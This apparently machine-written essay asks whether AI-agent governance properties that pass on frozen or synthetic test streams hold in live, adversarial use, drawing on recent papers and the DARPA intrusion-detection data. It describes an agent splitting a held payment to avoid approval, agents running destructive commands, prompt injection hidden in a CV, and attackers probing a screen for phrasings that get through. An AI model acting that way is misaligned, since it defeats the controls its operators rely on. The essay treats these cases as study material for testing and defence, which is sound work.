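# Whether AI governance properties verified on frozen streams hold on live, adversarial and evolving inputs

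## Governance layers, their properties and the streams they are tested on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model (software that produces text by predicting what comes next) chooses a step towards a goal, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, lists the parts as at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools for acting. An agent differs from a chatbot in having these tools, so its mistakes can go beyond bad text to actions such as moving money out of an account.

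Suppose an AI office assistant reads a small firm's email, pays its invoices, and keeps notes about suppliers, customers and how the staff like things done. Asked to pay this week's invoices, it might search the inbox, open three attachments, look up a supplier's bank details in its notes and then call the bank's payment tool, in an order nobody programmed. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the steps an agent takes on one task an "execution path", and stresses that two runs of the same agent on the same task can follow different paths. The assistant's notes also outlast the task, so a wrong note from March can misdirect a payment in June. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems of this kind, whose behaviour depends on state that built up earlier, such as stored preferences, permissions and open commitments.

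Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI agent reads, such as an email from a stranger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it. This can happen because the model receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's text as a single sequence and predicts the next token from all of it, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be fully fixed, and advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

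A governance layer is software outside an AI model that permits, blocks, records or reverses what the model does. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with robots, gives a fairly full list of its jobs, including checking proposed actions against policy, interrupting on anomalies, rolling back actions, calling in a human and writing the audit trail. The layer usually sits where an agent's request is about to become a tool call because, as *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) explains, software can still inspect the action there before it has any outside effect.

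Suppose an email arrives with a bill for £1,400. A message screen, which is part of the governance layer, classifies the email as harmless. The model reads it and proposes a payment, naming the tool, the payee and the amount. The proposal goes to the governance layer instead of the bank, and the layer checks it against the rules and earlier events before returning a decision. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) lists the options: allow the action at once, check further evidence, hold it for approval, deny it, defer it under uncertainty, or only record it where the layer has partial coverage. Here the layer finds no approval on file, so it holds the payment and asks the manager. It then logs the proposal, the decision and the outcome. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), that log entry is a sealed record designed to make later tampering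 detectable. If the manager approves, the approval becomes another event, and the layer allows the payment when the model proposes it again.

The comparison with earlier events carries a lot of the weight. Reading a customer database is harmless, and so is emailing an outsider, but the first followed by the second may be a leak, and no inspection of either step alone would reveal it. Kaptein and colleagues therefore write each rule as a function

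$$\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

where A identifies the agent, P is its path so far, s* is the action it now proposes, Σ holds facts that several agents share, and the output is the probability that carrying out s* would break the rule. Ordinary access control ("this agent may use email") is the special case that ignores P. They also require the function to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output, so that an auditor can run it again and get the same scores. Theirs is a conceptual framework with no experiments behind it, but it does make plain that a rule of this kind needs a history to work on.

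### Frozen, synthetic, replayed and live streams

That history is a stream: the ordered sequence of events (messages, tool results, proposed actions, updates) that a governance layer processes. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) defines an event as a tuple

$$e = (sq, \tau, a, k, attrs)$$

with a sequence number, a timestamp, the component that emitted the event, the kind of event, and its attributes. For the £1,400 bill these might be number 212, Tuesday at 09:14, the mail server, "message received", and then the sender, the subject line and the attachment.

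Whether a stream complies can depend on the order of its events and on the exact wording of the rule about that order. One possible rule requires approval before a transfer. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework from the bank Barclays, describes a different rule. Its monitor enters a "pending approval" state when it detects the call to the transfer tool, and it reports a violation unless a manager's approval follows within 60 seconds. A stream with a transfer at noon and a manager's approval 30 seconds later breaks the first rule but satisfies the second.

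A frozen stream is fixed before the test and stays the same on every run. A live stream is produced during operation, and its later events may depend on what the system has just done. A synthetic stream is written or generated for the test instead of recorded from real use. Replay means feeding a recorded stream to a governance layer whose decisions cannot alter the later events. For example, if the layer blocks a payment that went through in the recording, the next event is still a message from the supplier thanking the customer for the payment.

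A test stream is synthetic if its events were made up rather than recorded, and frozen if those events cannot respond to the system being tested. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) tests its controller on 42 cases that are both synthetic and frozen. Each is a hand-written, ordered event log in which scripted proposals replace a live agent. AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich, is also synthetic, but its environments respond to the agent. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 report from CAISI, the AI centre inside NIST, a real model works in AgentDojo's simulated office, bank, travel and chat environments. It calls simulated tools, and what it sees next depends on the calls it has just made. A log of real emails is frozen even though it is not synthetic.

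| | Events stay the same on every run | Later events depend on what the system does |
|---|---|---|
| **Events from real use** | A recorded log of last month's mail and payments | Live operation |
| **Events invented for the test** | The 42 hand-written logs of Bhadane and colleagues | The simulated workplaces of AgentDojo |

Real collections do not always fit into one row. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a working agent system's log of 1,801 verification events, of which 1,784 came from synthetic or other non-production activity and 17 from production. Calling it only a log from a running system would probably mislead readers about that split.

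### Four properties of the office assistant

A governance property is a stated claim about what the governed system will or will not do. The office assistant's operator would like four of them to hold:

- **A.** No payment above £1,000 goes out without a matching approval.
- **B.** The message screen misses under 1% of malicious messages.
- **C.** Confidential records never influence messages to outsiders.
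- **D.** The layer accepts a change to the assistant's notes or rules only if 200 held-out tasks show no loss.

Property A resembles rules already in the literature, but its word "matching" needs careful definition. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that can settle claims of up to $5,000 on its own; a senior person must sign off on anything larger. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before the money is paid, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it but no longer covers the claim. Similarly, a manager's approval of £1,400 to one supplier should not release £1,900, or £1,400 to a different bank account.

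B is a rate, so a single miss does not break it, but the set of messages it is measured over must be specified. A screen could miss one in a thousand of last year's attacks and one in five of some new kind, and whether B holds would then depend on the mix of attacks that arrives.

C is the hardest of the four to pin down, because a file can influence a message without being copied into it. If the assistant reads a confidential salary file and then uses it to choose the rate it offers a contractor, the file has influenced the message even though none of its text appears there. Kaptein and colleagues assign each completed step a sensitivity level. When the agent tries to send something outside, their rule divides the highest level the agent has touched so far by the highest level possible. An agent that has opened the most secret file therefore scores 1 on every outgoing email, even one unrelated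 to the file. The rule uses exposure, which software can observe, as a stand-in for influence, which is much harder to observe.

D concerns changes to the assistant itself. The operator sets aside 200 held-out tasks, so that neither the assistant nor whoever wrote a proposed change could use them in preparing it. The layer runs these tasks with and without the change and rejects the change if performance drops. Read literally, D is a claim only about this check, but the operator presumably wants a broader assurance that the assistant does not get worse at its job as its notes accumulate.

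Before launch, the operator tests the layer on a frozen stream of 10,000 events. The stream is synthetic because the assistant has not yet handled anybody's mail, and scripted proposals take the agent's place. It contains ordinary email, tool results, proposed payments, approvals, proposed changes to the notes and 300 malicious messages. The test finds no violations. Every payment above £1,000 that the layer released had a matching approval, the screen caught all 300 malicious messages, the testers traced no confidential record into an outgoing message, and every change the layer accepted had passed its 200 tasks.

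### Why testers freeze streams

Frozen streams are appealing largely because they make tests repeatable. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from four allied countries, warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical because of randomness in the model, differences in context, or changes in the environment. CAISI makes the same observation about an agent given the same task twice. If an engineer fixes a payment gate and a test with a live agent then passes, the fix may have worked, or the agent may have taken another path and never tried the payment. A frozen stream rules out the second explanation. Bhadane and colleagues replayed every case three times under each configuration and got byte-identical decision records. They point out that this checks whether the deterministic machinery is reproducible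 but does not measure reliability in live operation. Replaying 10,000 events a hundred times through a deterministic layer therefore yields no more evidence than replaying them once.

Freezing a stream also makes comparisons fair, because researchers can run two configurations on the same events, which never happens in live use. Bhadane and colleagues compared two configurations over the same logs. The first judged each proposal once and carried the permission forward, and the second rechecked the permission whenever a relevant fact changed. The final state of the cases ruled out 23 of the proposed actions, of which 15 still took effect under the first configuration and 1 under the second. The second also sent 14 of 43 proposals to a person, while the first sent 5. Because the events were identical, the difference in results must come from the rechecking. Its size could differ elsewhere,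 since the researchers wrote the rules and cases themselves and deliberately chose a comparator that could not recheck.

Replaying a frozen stream also takes less computation than running a live agent. The replay harness of Bhadane and colleagues makes no calls to a model or any outside system, whereas a live agent needs model calls throughout its path, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths of thousands of steps. Inventing events also saves time, since a small firm might need years to collect 300 genuine attacks and a tester can generate that many in an afternoon. Ding and colleagues propose a test protocol whose scripted episodes put an agent's memory through restarts, revoked permissions, deletion requests and hostile writes, which might never occur together in a month of ordinary use.

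Last, testing away from the live system avoids harming people. Testing property A on the live system would mean trying to get the assistant to send real money, and testing property C would put real people's records at risk. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends trying out agents in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of the working environment, before production. CAISI used a sealed-off container in place of the user's computer when it tested whether an attacker could get an agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address.

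Repeatability, fair comparison and fewer model calls are reasons to use a frozen log rather than a simulator that responds to the agent. They are good reasons for an engineer who has to decide within days whether a new version of the payment gate is better than the old one. Safety and less waiting are advantages of both methods, because a simulator is just as isolated as a frozen log and its events can also be invented instead of waited for.

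The operator has to decide which of A, B, C and D it can rely on after launch. The mail will then come from real senders, some of whom will try to get past the screen, and what they send next week may depend on what the assistant did this week. The assistant's notes will grow, and the firm's suppliers and rules will change. The operator has a clean result on 10,000 fixed events, but to rely on it after launch, it needs that result to hold on a stream that does not exist yet.

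## What a pass on a frozen stream establishes

The operator wants to get from "no violations in 10,000 fixed events" to "properties A to D will hold after launch". Written out line by line, the reasoning is:

1. The property held on the frozen stream.
2. Live inputs resemble the frozen ones.
3. Live inputs do not react to the system's decisions.
4. Nobody chooses live inputs in order to defeat the system.
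5. Neither the inputs nor the agent change over time.
6. So the property will hold in live use.

This is the transfer argument, and the test establishes only its first line. The next four lines are premises about the world after launch, and the operator needs other evidence for them.

A frozen stream can differ from live input in ordinary ways. The invented suppliers in the test might all send one invoice per email, while a real supplier sends a corrected bill that replaces half of an earlier one. If the stream contained no corrected bills, the clean result doesn't show whether the property holds for them.

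The clearest example of reaction is the £1,400 payment that the layer holds for approval. A live model still working on its task might split the bill into two £700 payments, neither of which needs approval. The scripted proposals in the operator's test could not do that. Property A, as worded, would still hold because no payment above £1,000 would have gone out, but the manager would have lost the control that A was supposed to provide.

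The 300 malicious messages in the test stayed the same whatever the screen did, but an opponent can reword a blocked email and send it again. Conditions also change without an opponent, as when suppliers switch banks, the firm raises its approval limit, the model's vendor releases a new version, or the assistant's notes pile up.

Resemblance and the last three premises are worth keeping separate because they call for different remedies, although a reaction, an attack or a change matters only because it makes live inputs unlike the tested ones. Recording a month of real mail would make the test inputs much more like live ones, but the recorded mail would not react to anything, and it would not include next year's attacks.

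How much of this argument the operator needs depends on the property. Suppose the payment tool sits behind a gate whose code blocks any payment above £1,000 unless there is an approval with the same payee, account and amount. No email can change the result of that comparison. The operator then has a reason to believe A that doesn't depend on any of the four premises, although it has its own assumptions, for instance that no payment can reach the bank by another route. The clean test is still useful for finding bugs in the gate.

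B has no such shortcut, because the operator cannot read a miss rate off the screen's code without knowing the mix of messages.

Read literally, D is a claim about the gate's code, much like A, but the operator wants a broader assurance from it. That assurance requires every premise: that future work resembles the 200 tasks and continues to do so, that accepted changes do not lead to later ones the tasks cannot judge, and that nobody plants a note that does well on all 200 tasks but causes harm elsewhere. A also depends on D, because D covers changes to the rules and one accepted change could rewrite the payment gate.

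| Property | What it is a claim about | What the clean test needs before it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** No large payment without approval | Every possible stream | All four premises, unless the gate's design rules out a violation whatever arrives |
| **B.** Screen misses under 1% | A rate | All four premises |
| **C.** No influence from confidential records | A comparison between runs | All four premises, and a test that compares runs |
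| **D**, as worded | Every possible stream | All four premises, unless the design guarantees that the check always runs |
| **D**, as the operator means it | Performance over future work | All four premises |

### Single runs and pairs of runs

The middle column of the table matters because a pass is worth something different for each kind of claim. Fred Schneider worked out part of this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that can only watch a system run and halt it before it breaks a policy, and he showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only under two conditions. The policy must judge each run by itself, without reference to other runs. And every violation must happen at some definite point, after finitely many events, such that nothing later can put it right. If P is the set of compliant streams and σ is a stream outside it, the second condition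 is

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \tau : \;\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

where σ with the subscript ≤ i means the first i events of σ, and τ is any continuation.

Property A meets both conditions. The violation happens when an unapproved payment leaves, and a later approval does not undo it. "Every held payment eventually gets an answer" fails the second condition, because the answer might still come, however long the manager has taken. The transfer rule of Wang and colleagues, under which a manager must approve within 60 seconds after the transfer, is an intermediate case, because a monitor can identify the breach as soon as the 60 seconds are up, but the money has already gone.

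For policies like A, passing any number of streams doesn't confirm that no stream can break the rule, though one failure refutes it. The operator's 10,000 events also form a single stream, so for a property that depends on history they can be closer to one trial than to 10,000. For example, if the gate has a bug that appears only when a manager approves a payment, withdraws the approval and then approves a different amount, a stream without that sequence will not expose the bug, however long it is.

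Property C fails Schneider's first condition. Suppose the assistant that read the salary file offers the contractor £450 a day. Nothing in that run shows whether the file influenced the number. To find out, a tester has to run the assistant again with a different salary file and everything else unchanged. If the offer drops to £380, the file had an influence. Computer scientists call the absence of such influence non-interference, and one way to write it is

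$$\forall r, r' \in R : \;\; \mathrm{pub}(r) = \mathrm{pub}(r') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{out}(r) = \mathrm{out}(r')$$

where R is the set of all runs the system can produce, pub(r) is the part of a run's input that is not confidential, and out(r) is what outsiders receive. The formula mentions two runs at once, so no inspection of one run can settle it.

Clarkson and Schneider named this class of claims in *Hyperproperties* (2010). An ordinary property is a set of runs, so each run can be judged on its own. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the system's possible runs taken together. Their examples include non-interference and a limit on mean response time across all runs. The second example puts rates such as B in the same broad class.

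Two runs can be enough to refute non-interference for a deterministic system, but no finite number of pairs of runs can confirm it. An agent built on a language model is usually not deterministic, so even refutation is harder, because the offer might have dropped from £450 to £380 by chance. The tester would need to run the agent many times with each salary file and compare how often each offer appears.

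The operator's test did none of this. Its testers searched outgoing messages for confidential text, which detects copying but not influence. Comparing pairs of runs would not have helped, because the test used scripted proposals in place of the agent. The script offers £450 whichever salary file is supplied, so the comparison would show no influence for any assistant. The operator could enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check from a single run, such as blocking all outside messages once the assistant has opened a confidential file. This rule resembles the exposure score of Kaptein and colleagues and, like it, would also block harmless messages.

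### What zero failures can show about a rate

B is where a clean result turns into a number. Suppose each malicious message has the same unknown probability p of getting past the screen, independently of the others. The probability that n messages in a row produce no miss is then

$$(1-p)^n$$

A large p would make a clean result surprising. By the usual convention, a 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

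$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures.

For 10,000 events without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.03%. If the live system processes 50,000 events a day, the test result is compatible with up to 15 violations a day, though the expected number is lower.

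The bound for property A is even weaker, because the layer can't break it on most events in the stream. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 events are proposed payments above £1,000. Only those 400 count as trials, so the bound is 0.75% of large payments.

The screen missed none of 300 malicious messages, which gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate, or 0.99% with the exact formula. Property B requires a miss rate under 1%, so the test supports it by a margin of only 0.01 percentage points. A single miss would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

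All of this assumes independent trials, but invented messages are often near copies of each other. If the tester wrote ten templates and produced 30 variants of each, and the screen treats all variants of a template alike, the 300 messages count as only ten independent trials and the exact bound is 26%.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) reports no false alarms in 90 attack-free runs of a governed group of agents, which made 630 tool calls in total. The reported upper bound on the false alarm rate is 3.3%, or 3/90, which counts each run as one trial. Counting each tool call as a trial would have given a bound under 0.5%, but calls within a run share a task and a history, so they are not independent.

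Zhou also applies the calculation to a different problem, which is how to tell whether an agent still runs the model it declares. A verifier feeds recorded prompts to the declared model again and compares the outputs. Zhou proves that if a substitute model passes n such checks, it diverges from the declared one on at most a share

$$\epsilon \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

of prompts, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%. This is the rule of three before the approximation. At 99% confidence, 50 prompts give a bound of about 9% and 500 prompts give 0.9%. The theorem requires independent prompts from a fixed distribution, and it bounds divergence on prompts from that same distribution.

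An attacker does not draw his messages at random from the tester's mix. Suppose the operator's screen misses 1 in 200 of the phrasings an attacker might use. A test on 300 random phrasings would still show no misses about 22% of the time. After launch, an attacker who finds one phrasing that gets through can send it every day, and the miss rate on his messages is then 100%. The 1% bound described the average miss rate over the tester's mix, so it does not apply to his messages.

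An attacker can use the same arithmetic to estimate how long the search will take. If a share p of phrasings gets through, 3/p random tries will find one that does with 95% probability. The attacker would need 600 emails for this screen, and about 300 for a screen that only just meets property B. Emails cost almost nothing, and an attacker who can learn from each blocked message will probably need fewer.

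Zhou's theorem has the same gap. A substitute model that misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts is a modest concern if prompts arrive at random, but a serious one if whoever built the model can also send the prompts. The gap did not matter much in Zhou's experiments, where hidden triggers were trained into three open models. Replay detected the substitution at least 90% of the time in each of 357 configurations, because the training had also changed the models' answers to ordinary prompts. This is encouraging evidence about those triggers, but it does not cover an attacker who manages to leave ordinary answers unchanged.

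### The streams behind published results

Seven governance systems from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what researchers test on, but not of how common each practice is.

Several of the teams wrote both the rules and the cases. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested a layer that answers each request with allow, review or deny, based on the matching rules and whether the request comes with the right documents. They generated 60,000 cases, 2,000 from each of 30 random seeds. The layer decided 98.9% of them correctly and never allowed a request that it should have reviewed or denied. As they acknowledge, the program that supplied the correct answers encodes the same rules as the layer. The result is therefore good evidence that the code implements the rules, but the test could not detect a bad rule, because the layer and the program would both apply it.

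Their second test scored the layer against independent human answers. Two people separately judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law, and they agreed on every one. The layer's accuracy was 80%. In all 30 errors it was more cautious than the people, sending a request to review that both would have allowed. It again made no false allows, here among the 70 cases that called for review or denial. If those 70 cases are treated as independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the false-allow rate. The same rule would give a bound of 0.005% for the 60,000 generated cases, but Mohsenzadegan and colleagues do not treat those as independent draws from a real deployment and instead compute their intervals across the 30 seeds.

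Wang and colleagues report that their framework, MI9, detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios. One Gemini model wrote the scenarios, a larger Gemini model generated the governance logs, and the first model, with a different prompt, judged the results. MI9's own detection logic uses fixed rules and needs no language model, so it is unclear how much of the 99.81% reflects those rules and how much reflects Gemini's simulation of them. The reported "false positive rate" of 0.0121% is false alarms divided by all detections, not by all harmless cases as is usual. MI9 blocked 57.8% of attempts at run time, well below the share it detected. Wang and colleagues say that validation in live production must complement the synthetic results, and they leave a dedicated adversarial evaluation to future work.

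Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 hand-written logs, of which 27 contained a failure and 15 were clean. They do not claim to estimate how often such failures occur in production, and they concede that a simpler policy engine could catch many of the same changes if it rechecked each action when it executed. The one harmful action that still took effect in their preferred configuration was valid when the controller released it, but a fact changed before the outside system had finished. How often that happens in live use depends on timing, which the writer of a log fixes in advance.

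Even a log from a running system may not show how a verifier performs in production. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* describes a verifier that decides whether to accept an agent's claim to have finished a task. It accepted 1,791 of the 1,800 claims with a known outcome, or 99.5%. But it blocked 8 of the log's 17 production events. By subtraction, it accepted the other 9 and all but one of the 1,783 non-production claims with a known outcome. The verifier may well have been right to block those 8, and 17 events are very few, so the difference gives no usable production rate. It does suggest that the 99.5% almost entirely describes the synthetic traffic. The paper calls the figure an accounting measure and rules out reading it as reliability in production.

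A checker can also record zero misses because it flags freely. An advisory checker in the same system rated 1,526 claims safe, and none of them turned out to be a false success, but it also flagged 518 claims as risky and was right about 2 of them. The operator's perfect score on 300 malicious messages has the same weakness until someone reports how many harmless emails the screen stopped.

In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, Metere (2026) tested enclawed, a hardened version of the open-source agent software OpenClaw, against scripted attacks in real Discord and Telegram channels. The gate that checks message content made no errors in a first run of 1,600 messages, half of them harmless, or in a later run of 80,000. However, a program had built the attack messages from templates, and each contained a pattern that the gate's detectors look for. Metere acknowledges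 this and calls a pass "a necessary lower bound, not a generalisation claim".

The larger run also shows, on a small scale, how a test stream can fail to resemble live traffic. The test program sent about 250 messages a second. A behaviour monitor in the commercial edition of enclawed treats more than 60 requests a minute from one sender as suspicious, and it flagged between 8,472 and 10,000 of every 10,000 harmless messages. Metere argues that this is correct behaviour and that the monitor would not flag them at normal rates. That is plausible, but a run at 250 messages a second cannot confirm it.

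To test for generalisation, Metere had ten language models write attack messages. A message counted if a classifier, using a broader version of the gate's own pattern list, recognised it as an attack. The gate blocked every counted message from the models that produced enough of them. However, an attack that neither list covers would drop out of the count instead of appearing as a miss. Adding six lines to the gate's list raised the number of leaked secrets it caught by 14.6%, which suggests the shorter list had let some through.

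Zhou separates three levels of validation. At the first, nine attacks on the system's structure, such as giving an agent a new tool without fresh authorisation, exist only as automated tests of individual functions. Zhou says these establish that the algorithms are correct, but not that the system resists real attackers. At the second, three attacks on the agent's behaviour come from an existing dataset, and the system can trace or detect them only after the fact. At the third, Zhou ran seven attacks in a working group of agents with real calls to a language model, and the system detected all seven. The model in that test was live, but the attacks were scripted, and nobody varied them after seeing the system detect them.

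*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes RiskGate, a system that allows an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimated bound on hidden risk by a safety margin. The paper supports the design by matching RiskGate's parts to published lists of agent failures and by working through two attacks mathematically. It reports no measurements and leaves quantitative tests to later work.

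The missing test matters less for one of their claims. Each stage of RiskGate can only tighten the previous stage's decision, so no later stage can turn a refusal into a permission. Marín and Chaudhary derive this from how the stages combine, but only for stages that run in sequence, and they leave the concurrent case open. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues prove a similar result for their layer, where no number of permissive rules can override a matching prohibition. These claims cover every stream, so a frozen test adds little beyond a check for bugs. How well RiskGate's risk estimates work, however, depends on the traffic it receives, so the lack of measurements leaves the claim about them unsupported.

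Property D probably has the thinnest published record. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with persistent state, in what they call a scoped map and not a census. They found more work on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing, recovering or giving it up. They call the step that checks new state before an agent relies on it "the missing gate", and rollback "the rarest capability".

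They also list conditions that an agent's state should meet over time. For example, deleting a record should also remove whatever the agent derived from it. An agent that forgets everything between tasks meets these conditions trivially. An assistant tested on a stream of 10,000 separate cases, each starting from an empty memory, would therefore score perfectly on deletion without ever having had to delete anything.

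## Synthetic inputs and real ones

The operator invented all 10,000 events in its test, so the clean result applies to real mail only to the extent that the events resemble it. An invented stream can mislead even if every message in it looks plausible. It may contain accidental regularities that a detector learns to rely on. If the same person wrote the stream and the rules, the stream will probably omit cases that the rules overlook. A live model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

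### The DARPA intrusion-detection data

Network security researchers encountered accidental regularities in synthetic data long before anyone built AI agents. An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network for attacks, much as the office assistant's screen monitors the inbox. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared such systems for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Real traffic contains private email and passwords, so the laboratory generated synthetic traffic. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) describes how the team modelled user behaviour, synthesised it, and recorded the resulting traffic. The team took care to make the traffic realistic, matching the protocol mix and hourly rates to those of a real Air Force base, imitating the word-pair statistics of English in the emails, and deliberately injecting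 errors.

In *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe a test that used more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Eight organisations entered 18 systems. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the best four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to catch.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that nobody outside the laboratory could tell whether the traffic was realistic. The laboratory claimed that it resembled samples from Air Force bases, but had published neither the statistics describing the real traffic nor its measures of similarity, apart from the word statistics of the emails. McHugh argued that the data's suitability had not been demonstrated and that systems developed on it might inherit its biases. He did not show that the data was wrong.

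He also passed on a warning from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in wordspotting (finding chosen words in recorded speech). Researchers in that field used shared test collections mainly to compare techniques, and Moshier had found that switching to another collection changed the outcome. The results became stable only when the collection was much larger. This weakens one of the arguments for frozen streams, because two versions of a payment gate can be compared fairly on the same 10,000 events and still rank in the opposite order on the next 10,000.

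Mahoney and Chan then showed how much the artificial traffic revealed about the attacks by building a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It examines only one byte of the packet that opens each incoming connection. During training on attack-free traffic, it records which of the 256 possible values occur. During testing, it raises an alarm when the byte takes a new value, unless another such anomaly occurred in the previous minute.

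The best version examined the third byte of the sender's internet address. It found 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms, which would have put it among the top systems of 1999. When Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university department's server, the same version found none of the attacks.

| Byte examined | Simulated traffic alone | Mixed with real traffic |
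|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 attacks, 43 false alarms | 0 attacks, 0 false alarms |
| Source address, first byte | 64 attacks, 41 false alarms | 4 attacks, 0 false alarms |
| Time to live (a counter that stops packets circulating for ever) | 24 attacks, 4 false alarms | 5 attacks, 43 false alarms |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 attacks, 0 false alarms | 4 attacks, 1,664 false alarms |

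The address result arose because the simulation used so few outside addresses. Only 29 different ones opened connections in the simulated training traffic, and half of them appeared in its first 0.1%. The real traffic had 24,924, and 53% of those appeared only in its second half. An unfamiliar address was therefore a good sign of an attacker in the simulation, whereas on a public web server it usually means a new visitor. The time-to-live result arose because many hostile packets had a value exactly 1 lower than the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated attacks and background on different machines.

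Their real traffic came from one university server, mostly in late 2002, so some of the differences may reflect the place and date rather than the simulation. For example, the real web requests named 807 different browsers and other programs, compared with 5 in the simulated requests, and a few years of new software must account for part of that gap. The address result is harder to explain this way, because a public server would have steadily received new visitors in 1999 too.

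Security evaluation changed slowly. Lincoln Laboratory had begun to move towards live testing before Mahoney and Chan published their analysis. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, by Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, describes LARIAT, a real-time test bed for developing and evaluating intrusion detection systems. Mahoney and Chan recommended injecting real traffic into the simulated background. When they tried this with five more serious detectors, the detectors found fewer attacks but for more plausible reasons. Even so, KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, reported that researchers were still using the old data, and a competition dataset derived from it, "for lack of anything better".

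The office assistant's operator could borrow the one-byte trick and run a few deliberately crude screens on the stream. Suppose the tester sent all 300 malicious messages from addresses that appear nowhere else in the stream. A screen that blocked every unfamiliar sender would then score 300 out of 300, but after launch it would block every new customer. If any crude screen does well, the attacks in the stream can be identified by a superficial feature, and the real screen's perfect score means much less than it seemed to. If they all do badly, that is reassuring but not conclusive, since the real screen might be using a subtler regularity.

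### When the same person writes the rules and the test

Artefacts get into a stream by accident. A different problem arises when the same people write the stream and design the system under test, because both then reflect the same beliefs about the world.

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, is unusually frank about this. The model, DEMM for short, is a method for deciding whether an agent's records are good enough to answer a question about a particular decision, such as who authorised it. A program goes through seven kinds of information, including who acted, what policy applied and what state the action left behind, and judges how far the records supply each. Its completeness score is an average,

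$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{p=1}^{7} w_p$$

where w is 1 for information the records fully supply, 0.5 by default for partial information, and 0 for information they cannot supply. The model's private reasoning, which no record can reconstruct, also counts as 1, because the method substitutes a description of what the agent had permission to do.

Solozobov ran the program on 140 synthetic scenarios. A conventional system without an agent scored 100%. On average, agents that asked humans for approval scored 13 percentage points lower, single agents 22 points lower, and groups of agents 40 points lower. Solozobov's theory predicted this order. But Solozobov also wrote the scenario generator and the scoring rules, which lower the score in situations where the theory predicts trouble. Solozobov lists this "self-fulfilling synthetic design" as the most serious threat to the paper's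 validity, concedes that the ordering fits the hypothesis by construction, and therefore presents the numbers as proof only that the method can run, not that it is right.

In the same paper, Solozobov applied the method to three real incidents in which coding agents ran destructive commands, including one that wiped out a course platform's infrastructure and its database. All three scored 57.1%, against 71.1% for the matching synthetic scenarios. The 14-point gap is close to the 14.3 points that each of the seven kinds of information is worth. One kind, a snapshot of what the agent had permission to do, was complete in every synthetic scenario because the generator put it there, but was missing from all three public accounts.

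This is suggestive, but weaker than comparing logs with logs. Solozobov worked from public reports, so the companies may have held permission records they never published. Three incidents with identical profiles are also a small sample.

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) is a benchmark of 64 synthetic cases. Each case starts with complete records, and in most cases a program then removes or corrupts part of them, such as the approval or the policy. One of the simple checkers tested marks the records as sufficient whenever they include a trace of the agent's steps. It wrongly marked them as sufficient in 48 of the 64 cases (75%).

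That figure depends heavily on how Solozobov composed the set. Of the 64 cases, 56 have insufficient records, so a checker that passed every case would be wrong on 87.5%. The trace checker passed 48 of those 56 cases, or 86%, and this rate depends less on the share of insufficient records in the set. If only one live decision in ten had insufficient records, with the same mix of faults, the checker would wrongly pass about 9% of all decisions. Solozobov says the benchmark does not estimate how often such gaps occur in production.

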